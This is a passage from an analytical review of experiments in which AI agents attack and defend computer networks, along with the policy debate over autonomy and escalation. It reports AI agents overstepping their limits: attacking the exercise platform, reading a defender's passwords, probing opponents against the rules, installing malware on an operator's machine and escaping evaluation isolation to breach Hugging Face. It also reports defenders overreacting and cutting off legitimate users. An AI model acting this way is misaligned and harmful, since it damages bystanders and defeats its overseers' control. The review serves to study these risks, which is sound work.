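| Blue agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Red agent gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Team patched a flaw and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Team did both and kept the enemy out | 7 | 15.2% |
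| Red agent captured the user flag | 6 | 13.0% |
| Red agent captured the root flag | 1 | 2.2% |

Initial access means that the red agent could log in to the rival's machine or run commands on it.

Twelve matches were draws, and in nine of them both teams kept full availability and captured no flags. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the 11 decisive wins to captured flags. But in two of those three, both teams captured the user flag and the team with better availability won, so flags decided only one match.

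In that match, the winning red agent found a public file server holding a record of previously typed commands. The record contained a database password that also worked for remote login. Once inside, the agent noticed that a copy of Python could run with full privileges and used it to take the root flag. Its team won by 350 points to 100, despite losing three-quarters of its availability points.

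### Defenders that damaged their own services

The last match was played on a machine called Illogical, which had weak access controls and let outsiders influence which files it used. Both blue agents found and patched a flaw, and neither red agent got in. Even so, one team received none of its 200 availability points and the other received only 50, so the second team won 50 to 0. In an earlier match on the same machine, both teams had also patched a flaw and kept the attackers out, but each had lost half its availability points.

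Balassone and colleagues report that blue agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Of the 25 entries that patched something, 14 lost availability points, compared with seven of the 21 that patched nothing. Teams also lost points for reasons other than patching. On one machine, one team received 0 availability points and the other 40, although neither had patched anything or suffered an intrusion.

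A team could also win without patching its machine. In a match on a machine called Juggler, neither team's red agent broke in. One blue agent patched a flaw, and its team finished with 171 points. The other blue agent found nothing to patch, and its team won with 200. As in the 2016 final, patching a flaw could lose a team more points than leaving it unpatched.

### A race to the same flaw

A match on a machine called Opera shows how the two sides could affect each other. The machine ran a website that inserted a visitor's email address into a page template without checking it, so an attacker could submit template commands instead of an address.

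Team 1's red agent tried a series of such commands and found one that read files on team 2's machine. Meanwhile, team 1's blue agent repaired the same flaw on its own machine, along with two others. One of the other two was in a countdown page that let visitors call any function in the program, and the agent restricted the page to date and time functions. It then saw in the server's records that team 2's attacks on that page were receiving an "Invalid function" reply, and concluded that its patches were working. Team 2's blue agent found the template flaw only after team 1 had exploited it.

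The match still ended in a 200–200 draw because team 1 captured no flag. The published log shows the team's red agent reading files but failing to run commands, so counting this as initial access seems generous unless the agent later got further.

Team 1's defender checked its work against live attacks, which no system in the AI Cyber Challenge could do. The study did not track exploit reuse, so it does not show whether any team used a captured attack against its rival.

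### Do attackers have an advantage?

Balassone and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to compare the rate of initial access with three measures of defence. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two true rates were equal. Researchers conventionally call a gap significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure of defence | Defence rate | Initial access rate | p-value |
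|---|---|---|---|
| Patched a flaw | 54.3% | 28.3% | 0.019 |
| Patched with full availability | 23.9% | 28.3% | 0.81 |
| Patched with full availability and kept the enemy out | 15.2% | 28.3% | 0.21 |

They conclude that defenders do better by the first measure but that the stricter measures show no significant difference. They present this as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers. The conference version (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity AI*) uses the same data but calls the result an "empirical refutation" of that view.

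The data do not support such a strong claim. With only 46 entries, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. For the strictest measure of defence, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 4-point advantage for defence to a 30-point advantage for attack, so the study cannot rule out a large advantage for attackers.

The only significant result compares two tasks of unequal difficulty. A blue agent succeeded if it repaired any flaw on a machine it fully controlled, while a red agent had to break into a machine that another agent was defending. Patching also did not clearly keep attackers out. In the published results, red agents entered eight of the 25 machines whose defenders patched something (32 percent) and five of the 21 whose defenders patched nothing (24 percent). Some patches probably came too late, and machines with obvious flaws may have been easier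 to patch and to attack.

The statistical test also treats attack and defence results as independent, although they come in matched pairs. Balassone and colleagues call this conservative, meaning that it makes a significant difference harder to find, but that is true only if attack and defence tend to succeed together. An exact McNemar test, which pairs each team's attack with its own defence, gives a p-value of 0.017 for the first comparison, slightly lower than theirs. For the strictest comparison it gives 0.24, higher than their 0.21, so their method was not conservative there. Neither test accounts for both teams in a match facing the same machine, or for four machines appearing twice.

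Other features of the matches limit what they can show about attack and defence in general:

- Both sides used the same model, so the matches do not show what happens when one side has a better one.
- Fifteen minutes may have been too short for attacks with several stages. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have since run longer exercises on larger networks.
- People sometimes stepped in. They redirected agents that had lost focus and suggested another method when red agents struggled with a networking tool, though the agents did not always follow the advice.
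- Hack The Box closed this competition format in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the matches under the same conditions.

The usual argument that attackers have the advantage also depends on conditions absent from the matches. Organisations can take months to install patches, and attackers can keep trying until something works. In the matches, a patch took effect at once on the only machine that mattered, and attackers had 15 minutes. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that their setting does not reproduce the slow patching of real organisations. Anthropic drew the opposite lesson from entering its Claude models in seven competitions in 2025. It expects defenders to face the harder task in the near term, because AI makes simple attacks easy to automate and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

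Two of the seven researchers, including the lead author, work for Alias Robotics, and the paper ends by recommending that defenders adopt the company's CAI software. This is a reason to rely on the paper's counts more than on its conclusions.

### Adding game theory to the agents

Alias Robotics next tried to improve how its agents choose their moves. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, a different paper with the same main title, introduce a guidance system called G-CTR. The earlier game models mostly concerned when to attack or patch, while G-CTR calculates which route an attacker should take and where a defender should look. It works in four steps, which it repeats as the agent works:

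1. A language model reads the agent's log and draws an attack graph. The points are things the agent has found, such as a service or a flaw, and the lines show how an attacker could move between them.
2. The program estimates how difficult each route is from the messages, text and money the agent has spent on it.
3. A solver treats the graph as a zero-sum game. The attacker chooses a route, and the defender chooses a point to inspect without knowing where the attacker is.
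4. The language model turns the solution into written advice, which the program adds to the agent's standing instructions.

The solver assumes that an attacker moves forward a random number of steps between inspections, two on average. If *d* is the number of steps from the attacker's starting point, the chance of finding the attacker at a given point on the route is proportional to

2^*d* ÷ *d*!

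On a route with three steps to the target, this gives the starting point a weight of 1, each of the next two points a weight of 2, and the target a weight of 4/3. A defender that knew the route and inspected the first point after the start would catch the attacker about 32 percent of the time.

Since the defender does not know which route the attacker will take, it has to divide its attention. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the solution is to watch one point 67 percent of the time and another 33 percent, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 3.5 percent. The reliability of that figure depends on the graph and the difficulty estimates used to calculate it.

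The developers first tested the guidance on an attacker with no opponent. Without guidance, it captured the flag in two of 15 attempts. It succeeded in three of 15 when a fixed template turned the solver's results into advice, and in six of 14 when a language model wrote the advice. The difference between two in 15 and six in 14 could be chance (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.11). The developers also didn't test advice written by the language model without the game theory, so a written summary of progress might have helped by itself.

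### The claimed two-to-one advantage

The developers then ran attack-and-defence matches on two machines, Cowsay and Pingpong, which they rated "very easy". Every agent used alias1, the company's own language model. Teams with different kinds of guidance played against a team with none. The table shows the share of matches the guided team won and lost. The rest were draws.

| Who received guidance | Cowsay: won / lost | Pingpong: won / lost |
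|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33.3% / 42.9% | 19.0% / 23.8% |
| Defender only | 57.1% / 28.6% | 25.0% / 15.0% |
| Both, with separate graphs | 52.9% / 23.5% | 13.6% / 31.8% |
| Both, sharing one graph and all their information | 38.1% / 33.3% | 52.4% / 28.6% |

The main claim, that the sharing team beats an unguided one by roughly two to one, is based only on the Pingpong result, where the ratio is 1.8 to 1. On Cowsay, the sharing team barely came out ahead.

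The number of matches is also unclear. The paper reports 25 per pairing, but 25 matches can't produce a figure of 52.4 percent, because each match would count for 4 percent. The Pingpong percentages fit 11 wins, six losses and four draws in 21 matches. If the two teams had been equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would have occurred about a third of the time.

By the same calculation, the sharing team won 19 times and lost 13 across both machines, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. The team that guided only its defender won 17 times and lost nine, or about 1.9 to 1. The results against unguided teams therefore don't show that sharing was the best arrangement.

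The evidence for sharing is stronger in direct matches between the two kinds of fully guided team. The sharing team won 55 percent and lost 15 percent on Cowsay, and won 42.9 percent and lost 14.3 percent on Pingpong. Together, these percentages are consistent with 20 wins and six losses, a split that would be unlikely between equal teams. But the sharing team's attacker and defender shared both a graph and their information. No team shared information without the game theory, so the benefit may have come simply from two agents telling each other what they had found.

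Guiding only the attacker did not help on either machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that the attacker gave more weight to the advice in its standing instructions than to newer information, so it kept trying a recommended route after that route had stopped working. If so, a plan made for one state of the rival's machine can hinder the attacker once the rival changes that machine.

### Newer models

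Newer models have far surpassed Claude Sonnet 4. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) selected six of the strongest models for hacking tests, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 but none from Sonnet 4's generation. Alias1 is also out of date, having solved 14 of 33 challenges in a public set of hacking problems, while its successor, released three months later, solved 25. The success rates in the 23 matches are therefore a poor guide to how current agents would perform. They also give little indication of whether attackers or defenders have gained more, since both can use the newer models.

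Alias Robotics has also matched different models against each other. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes 20-minute matches on ten machines between alias1 and two rivals, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. However, alias1 is the company's own model, and all three models date from 2025.

The closest comparisons involving models in use in 2026 come from US collegiate cyber defence competitions, in which student teams protect networks against professional hackers for two days. Anthropic entered teams of Claude agents. Unlike in attack-and-defence matches, defending teams may not attack, and people directed the agents on the attacking side.

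In the western regional final in March 2026, the Claude team came fifth of nine. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, by an attacker who writes as qweary (2026), reports that the defending agents began shutting services down after the attackers sent them a message suggesting that some of their services were compromised. The agents took a long time to recover. Another attacker had just disabled the team's router, so the message may not have been the only cause. This is one participant's account, but it describes a kind of provoked overreaction that the CAGE experiments did not test. The defending agents also broke the rules by probing the attackers' systems, and the organisers had to intervene.

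At the national final in April, a defending team of up to 32 Claude agents came seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Two security professionals attacked it with Claude Code. While one was out buying lunch, an agent detected that a defending team had installed new software, found its default password, broke into the machine and passed the password to the other attacking agents. The professionals otherwise kept their agents to narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes. Another attacker's agent had started installing malware on its own operator's computer to see what the malware would do.

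## Test networks where attacking and defending agents react to each other

The 23 matches each pitted agents against each other on single machines for 15 minutes. Cyber ranges allow longer attacks on whole networks, but most have no defender and measure only how far an attacker gets. Because no defender changes the network, every model faces the same task and scores are easy to compare. But the attacker can also set off any number of alarms without a response.

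### Ranges in which nobody responds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses ranges of this kind. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) gives results for that range, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the times and costs.

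| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The results show that a hardened network can be compromised when nobody responds. No defender was active during the runs, so they did not test whether one would have noticed and stopped an attack that typically lasted 15 hours or more.

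AISI had acknowledged this limit in its Frontier AI Trends Report, writing that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the institute plans to simulate defended networks with real-time incident response. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the research organisation RAND also calls for tests with active defenders.

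An attacker has no reason to hide on a passive range, and models may have improved least at evading detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94 percent for Sol to 100 percent for Astra on simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51 to 52 percent on evading detection.

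### The same networks with and without a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added a defender to networks that an attacker had already faced without one. The attacker in these comparisons was always Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that Alias Robotics designed to run on a customer's own computers.

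The attacker started from one machine with standard security-testing tools and had to discover the rest of the network. The defenders had administrative access to the machines they protected. They could change firewall rules and passwords, stop suspicious programs, isolate machines and set up decoys.

Two of the networks came from MHBench, an open-source test platform. One had six machines and the other had 30, with one flag on each machine, and every session lasted an hour. The researchers tried one defender on a single important machine, a separate defender on every machine, and one central defender with full control of all the machines. The table gives the cost of the Opus defenders.

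| Defence | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines | Cost, 6 machines | Cost, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 | – | – |
| One machine defended | 4 | 18 to 21 | $10.39 | $1.85 to $2.30 |
| One defender per machine | 0 | 0 | $11 | $63 |
| One central defender | 0 | 0 | $2.81 | $1.31 |

Placing a defender on one web server of the larger network protected only two more of the 30 flags than having no defender, because the attacker went through a neighbouring machine with the same weakness. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the defender with protecting 40 percent of the flags, but the attacker missed a third of them even with no defender present.

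The defenders' seemingly complete success, shown by the zeros in the table, may have harmed the network's users. The researchers had told the defenders to keep services running, but on the 30-machine network they set firewalls to refuse traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. The study counted captured flags and did not measure availability, so nobody knows how much legitimate work could have continued.

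The two sides also interacted little in these sessions. The defenders finished their initial work in 3 to 15 minutes, while the attacker needed 22 to 29 minutes to capture its first flag on an undefended network. A defender that controlled every machine could therefore close the network before the attacker captured a flag.

### Longer attacks on two larger networks

The other two networks came from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies exercises to governments and armed forces. One represented a technology company and had about 20 machines, with reused passwords, and default passwords on its monitoring software. The other, a military exercise, had about 15 machines and represented a healthcare provider and a government agency behind separate firewalls. The defenders received a map of the network, access to its monitoring software and a 30-minute head start.

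| Network | Defender | Length | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military exercise | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16 |
| Military exercise | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
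| Military exercise | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

The attacker discovered 13 machines on the company network. The 16 machines on the military network include some outside the original plan.

The Opus defender's run on the company network included a chain of reactions. The defender changed all the passwords in the company's user-account system, and the monitoring software recorded the commands it used, including the new passwords. But the defender had left the factory password on the monitoring software. The attacker logged in there, read an administrator's new password and took control of the company's accounts.

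The defender's countermeasure revealed the information the attacker used to defeat it, as a published patch can. The leak came from ordinary software working normally. It could not have happened in CybORG, because CybORG's designers list every action and its effects in advance.

The alias2-mini defender noticed suspicious connections within about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus, and removed malicious software left by an earlier simulated intrusion. But it changed no passwords. In the fourth hour it disabled password login on its own machine without setting up another way in, which locked it out for the rest of the exercise.

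Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran each defended condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They report that the Opus defender cut the number of machines lost on the company network from 11 to 6. But the attacker also took only six in the first undefended session, when crashing workstations held it back. The time to compromise rose from four hours to 12, which is better evidence that the defender made a difference.

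The comparison on the military network is uneven too, since the attacker had about 48 hours without a defender and less than seven with one. A fairer benchmark is its first undefended session, in which it compromised three machines in a little over four hours. It compromised none when a defender was present, but the defender may not be the only reason. The network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts, and the attacker failed even against the alias2-mini defender, which put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network.

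*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* mainly claims that defenders reduced attacker success to between 0 and 55 percent. The upper figure matches the ratio of six machines lost with an Opus defender to 11 lost without one. The range leaves out the alias2-mini defender's failure on the company network and the MHBench runs with one defended machine, in which the attacker still captured 60 to 70 percent of the flags.

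### Twenty more runs against active defenders

The same research group used the two larger networks again in June 2026. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had Opus 4.6 imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. Each imitation attacked each network twice, once against each defender model, which gave 20 runs of about six hours each.

| Network | Defender | Average machines lost | Range |
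|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 4.6 | 2 to 8 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 9.8 | 6 to 12 |
| Military exercise | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Military exercise | alias2-mini | 0.4 | 0 to 2 |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten runs on the company network as wins for the attacker and all ten on the military network as successful defences or draws. They conclude that the network's layout decided the outcome, whichever model defended it. The split is less clear than these totals suggest, because they counted the loss of two machines as a win for the attacker on the company network but as a successful defence on the military one. In the military case, the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended.

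The networks also differed in ways other than layout, and the study had no undefended runs. On the company network, the smaller model lost about twice as many machines on average as the larger one, which suggests that the choice of defender mattered a good deal there.

In eight of the ten company runs, the attacker took over the software that the defender used to manage other machines and sent commands through it. One defender caused five incidents through its own overly aggressive security changes. Another ran a script that left a readable password on a workstation, which the attacker found and used.

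The study was mainly about attribution, which means identifying who is behind an attack. The attacker began with the same techniques whichever group it imitated. On the company network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques it used also appeared in the imitated group's public profile. An automated defender that used such evidence to choose whom to retaliate against could blame the wrong state.

### Repeating one attack after each repair

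When both sides adapt, it is hard to tell whether a defence worked or the attacker made different choices. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the attack fixed. Its system works on an emulated company network that runs the real internal software of commercial firewalls, switches and routers.

1. An automated attack tool runs a scripted attack from a machine it already controls, and the system records which steps succeed.
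2. One language-model agent suggests a defence, such as a firewall rule. A second writes the device commands, and a third criticises them and sends them back for correction, up to a fixed number of times.
3. The system applies the commands, and the tool repeats the same attack.
4. Another agent compares the two attacks step by step. The system also checks that machines can still reach each other and the internet.

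A defence succeeds if it passes both connection checks and reduces the attack's progress at all, even if only from eight steps to seven.

Frydman and colleagues tested 1,782 attempted defences on three networks, against ransomware, data theft, attackers moving between machines, and data smuggled out through the internet's address system. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. The full system succeeded 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 10.7 percent for a single agent that did every job. About three-quarters of the improvement came from dividing the work between agents, and the rest came from the rounds of criticism.

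The researchers also left successful defences in place while adding new ones. By the fourth defence, the attack completed 52 percent fewer steps. Further defences brought no more improvement, even though the attacker never changed its plan.

*COHORT* does more than *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* to protect legitimate use, because it rejects any change that cuts basic connections. But a network could pass its checks with a broken email or payroll system. Frydman and colleagues also deliberately excluded attackers that respond to defences, so their results do not show how long a successful repair would last against such an attacker.

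### Response time, cost and stronger models

In *Synthetic APTs*, seven of the ten defenders on the company network noticed the attack, taking between eight minutes and two hours. The fastest still lost all 12 machines. In the two runs with the smallest losses, the defender had changed the network's account passwords before the attack began.

The Opus defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* acted quickly on the military network, noticing the attacker after 32 minutes and blocking it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours looking for a way around the block but didn't find one.

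The cheapest full defence on MHBench cost $1.31 and used a single agent to control 30 machines. Giving each machine its own Opus agent cost $63 and protected no more flags. The smaller model's costs were erratic, at $51 for six agents and $2.15 for 30. AISI's attack costs of $168 and $429 are not comparable because they come from newer models working for many hours on a different network.

It is also unclear which side gains more from a stronger model. On eight undefended MHBench networks, alias2-mini captured none of the 164 flags, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. As defenders, though, the two models prevented the loss of flags equally well in almost every MHBench test. Locking down a known network seems to require much less skill than breaking into an unfamiliar one. The stronger model did help on the company network, where the defender had to decide which weaknesses mattered.

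Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will stay difficult as models improve, because attackers and defenders will gain equally. Their experiments do not test this, because none of them changed the attacker's model while a defender was present. AISI's runs do not test it either, because the newer models had no opponent.

### The distance from live networks

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that, during development, attackers that could not reach their targets attacked the platform hosting the exercise and the defender's computer. The researchers had to forbid this explicitly. In another trial, both agents' files were on the same computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrative passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

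Two organisations with systems on live networks would have no common organiser to add such rules. In the exercises on the two larger networks, the defender's instructions also protected the attacker by forbidding the defender to cut off remote access to the attacking machine if it found that machine.

Other conditions favoured the defender. It began work before the attacker arrived, whereas a real defender may start with an intruder already inside. The attackers also made thousands of login attempts, although the researchers had told them to move quietly. A stealthier attacker would probably have stayed hidden for longer.

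Each exercise also had only one attacker. RAND observed one model saving time and money by building on another model's progress against a target. On a live network, an incomplete repair could let a third party build on an earlier attacker's progress in the same way.

People had small but important roles in these experiments. Operators sometimes sent an agent the word "continue" when it stopped to wait for instructions, and *COHORT* leaves human staff to install its defences on a live network. Each agent only attacked or only defended, so defenders could not strike back and attackers had no network of their own to protect. In the 2016 final and the 23 matches, each side did both, but only with small programs or single machines.

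## What the cases show about unsupervised exchanges, and what they cannot show

The cases differ in how far one machine could affect another and in what its defence put at risk.

| Case | Who could act on whom | Who carried the attacks | Time from move to response | Freedom to adapt | Cost of defending | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge final, 2016 | Seven systems attacked one another | Referee | 6 to 12 minutes for a patch | Preset rules, no learning during play | One round offline per patch | No real users; test requests stood in for them |
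| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | Nobody attacked a rival | Referee, after each deadline | No response possible | Each system revised only its own work | No downtime, but wrong patches lowered the score | None |
| CAGE Challenge 2 | One defender against one attacker | Simulator | One simulated step | Scripted attacker, defender trained beforehand | 1 point per restored machine | Simulated users, with no score of their own |
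| CAGE Challenge 4 | Five defenders against several red agents | Simulator | Up to five simulated steps | Scripted attackers; later ones trained against fixed defenders | 1 point per restoration, plus users' lost work | Simulated users, scored directly |
| Hack The Box matches | Two teams, each attacking and defending | The agents | Any time within 15 minutes | Both sides could change plans | Lost availability points | No real users; service checks stood in for them |
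| Dynamic ranges of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | One attacking side against one or more defenders | The agents | Minutes to hours | Both sides could change plans | No penalty | Unknown |

The tests on the dynamic ranges were the closest to a live exchange, but they provide the weakest evidence of its side effects. Agents there could run almost any command, and nobody measured the effect on users. The 2016 final and CAGE Challenge 4 both scored the quality of service, but their machines had only a short list of moves.

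### Losses that no opponent caused

Defenders often damaged what they were protecting. One builder estimated that five of the seven finalists in 2016 lost more points through defence than they saved. Trained CAGE defenders restored healthy machines, and defenders on one range made every server unreachable. These failures had different causes, so a remedy for one would not fix the others. The cause was a wrong forecast of attacks in 2016, false alarms in CAGE, and the lack of a measure of service on the range.

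Lohn, Knack and colleagues had already warned in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023) that an agent could overreact to an imagined threat, or that an attacker could deceive it in ways that would not fool a person. They wrote the study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute.

Software faults and exhausted resources determined much of the rest. In three failures that opponents did not cause, Mayhem could not keep up with its own data in 2016, a large program probably filled several systems' disks in 2025, and a defender on a cyber range locked itself out of its own machine.

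The scoring rules largely determined how much a machine gained by attacking. In 2016, attacks were worth little compared with a working service, while in the Hack The Box matches they were worth much more. Yet the 2016 machines attacked freely, because a failed attack carried no penalty. Neither contest is evidence that machines are aggressive or restrained by nature.

### Defence without approval

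In a narrow sense, machine-speed defence works without human approval. Trained defenders prevented nearly all the loss from the CAGE scripts they had practised against, and one range defender blocked an intruder 16 minutes after noticing it.

No case ran the same defence with and without human approval of its actions. The nearest comparison comes from the Swedish military range, where human operators did far better than the automated defenders. The operators chose the actions themselves, so the test does not show what happens when a person only approves or rejects a machine's proposals.

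The timings suggest that there would often have been time for a person to approve the machines' actions. In the 2016 final, a finished patch had to wait for the round to end, so approving it before then would have caused no delay. Mechanical Phish made 107 patch submissions in a little over nine hours, about one every five minutes. Nobody could have checked a rewritten program in that time, but a supervisor might have stopped the machine from withdrawing all its sound patches at once. On the ranges, attackers usually needed between 20 minutes and many hours to reach their goals.

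CSET and CETaS also doubt that speed always favours full automation. They accept that an agent loses its speed advantage if it waits for approval at every step. But large file transfers take time even for machines, and an automated attacker may go slowly to avoid detection. A defender could also slow its network during an attack, or switch to manual operation, so people can keep up. Even human defenders rarely have full authority to act without approval.

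The volume of work is a better argument for automation than the need for fast reactions. In *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, Scharre (2018) recalls testifying to a US Senate committee in 2015 alongside Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency. Alexander said that the Department of Defense had 15,000 separate networks to protect and that patching them by hand took months. He concluded that "the humans should be out of the loop." No contest had nearly that many networks, but the many false alerts in CAGE Challenge 4 posed the same problem on a smaller scale.

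The trained defenders were also very small systems. According to CSET and CETaS, the CAGE Challenge 2 winner's neural networks had 20,938 parameters (the values adjusted during training) in total, compared with 8.2 million in the network of AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go. The winner also considered only 36 of the possible actions. CSET and CETaS found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use in 2023. In February 2025, "Full Auto" defence was still an aspiration of a British military programme, but the *ARCD Newsletter* (2025) from Frazer-Nash, one of the programme's contractors, described the concepts ready for use as support for human defenders.

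CSET and CETaS propose matching a system's autonomy to the complexity of each action and the harm an error would do. The cases suggest that a machine could set up decoys alone, because this takes few resources and is usually easy to undo. Refusing all traffic by default can stop a whole organisation working, and the range results give no reason to let a machine decide that without human approval. People could review a machine's record of its actions afterwards without slowing it, provided they can understand the record. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) made progress on this with two CAGE Challenge 2 defenders. They grouped the many states and actions into simpler categories and tracked important events, which helped explain why the defenders succeeded or failed.

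### Escalation

The cases give little support to a second inference, that unsupervised exchanges escalate, meaning that each side answers the other with harsher means, new targets or new participants. Attacks did multiply in some cases. In the 2016 text game, the number of systems exploiting every rival rose from two to four. But those systems would have attacked anyway once they had an exploit, so the increase reflects the discovery of exploits rather than retaliation. Even the four-step duel of 2016 may have been two machines following their own fixed rules.

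The contests removed most of the decisions that could lead to escalation or prevent it. One is attribution, the judgement of who is behind an attack. A state that retaliates against the wrong country creates a second conflict. In 2016 every system could attack every other under the rules, so blaming the wrong rival had no consequences. The CAGE challenges and the ranges had one attacking side, and everyone knew which it was.

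States also communicate by warning a rival, demonstrating a capability without using it, or leaving an attack unanswered to calm a dispute. The contest systems had no way to threaten a rival or offer it a truce. When Mayhem stopped attacking in 2016, rival systems could not determine whether the cause was deliberate restraint, a lack of exploits or a malfunction, and knowing the cause would not have changed their scores.

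The organisers' list of targets restricted contest systems to attacking programs or machines in the game, so they could not retaliate elsewhere. A state can answer an intrusion with sanctions, military force or an attack on a different network. A test's boundary can fail, however. OpenAI said that in July 2026 its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI identified its models five days after the platform disclosed the attack.

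No system had to decide when to stop, because the organisers ended each contest. A fixed end weakens the case for restraint. If both sides know which round is last, neither risks reprisals for attacking in it, so each expects the other to attack then, whatever it did earlier. Restraint in the round before therefore can't prevent that attack, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

The best-known warning about escalation comes from an analogy with financial markets. Trading programs have reacted to one another so fast that prices collapsed within minutes, in what traders call flash crashes. Scharre argues that automated hacking back, in which a system counterattacks without a human decision, could similarly cause a "flash cyberwar". His *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) points out that regulators control flash crashes with circuit breakers, which halt trading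 when prices move too quickly, whereas no authority can halt a war this way.

The analogy with automated trading makes a flash cyberwar conceivable, but it does not show how likely one is. Trading programs send orders to one market, where each order takes effect at once, whereas the intrusions on the ranges needed many steps, and some took most of a day. Scharre acknowledges that no examples of automated hacking back are publicly known, though secrecy makes it hard to be sure. He does describe a real exchange over Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers from 2008, but it ran at human speed. The worm's designers released as many as five variants as security specialists found ways to counter it, often within weeks.

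Cyber weapons can do wide damage without any exchange. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), another essay by Scharre, contrasts two self-spreading programs. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, infected computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards kept it from damaging anything but its target in Iran. The Russian NotPetya worm of 2017 had no such safeguards, and it spread far beyond Ukraine and did $10 billion of damage. No contest let an attack spread to outsiders' machines, so none measured this risk.

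### Delegating authority in advance

The third inference is that states must authorise machines beforehand, because people will be too slow once an exchange begins. Policy writers disagree about how autonomous the machines in the 2016 final were. Mike Walker, who ran the final, told Scharre that they had crossed a line into true autonomy because they created their own knowledge in the form of new patches. CSET and CETaS call them "not particularly autonomous", because people had prescribed most of their techniques and they used almost no machine learning.

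Both descriptions are fair, because they concern different tasks. The machines produced exploits and patches that nobody had written for them, but their builders had largely decided in advance when to use them. The final is good evidence that a state could delegate technical work, but poor evidence about delegating the decision whether to attack, which is the subject of the argument over authority.

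Some teams in the final used measures of the kind David Brumley calls "counter-autonomy", which attack the weaknesses of an opponent's automated system rather than those of its software. Rubeus's decoy is one example, although Scharre writes that the final did not include counter-autonomy. Brumley's own team had built a patch that would attack the tools of anyone who analysed it, but did not use it. Such measures weaken the case for delegation, because an opponent can provoke or mislead a machine that has authority to act.

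Officials disagreed about how much authority to give machines. Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, told Scharre that the department would let machines make some defensive decisions, including launching a cyber counterattack. He acknowledged that a machine might respond to an attack by disabling a control system, and that an airplane might crash as a result although nobody had decided to shoot it down, but he thought automated safeguards and human oversight could manage the risk. Another defence official, Tousley, saw a role for autonomy only in defence. The ethicist Patrick Lin had warned the United Nations in 2015 that autonomous cyber weapons could automatically escalate a conflict.

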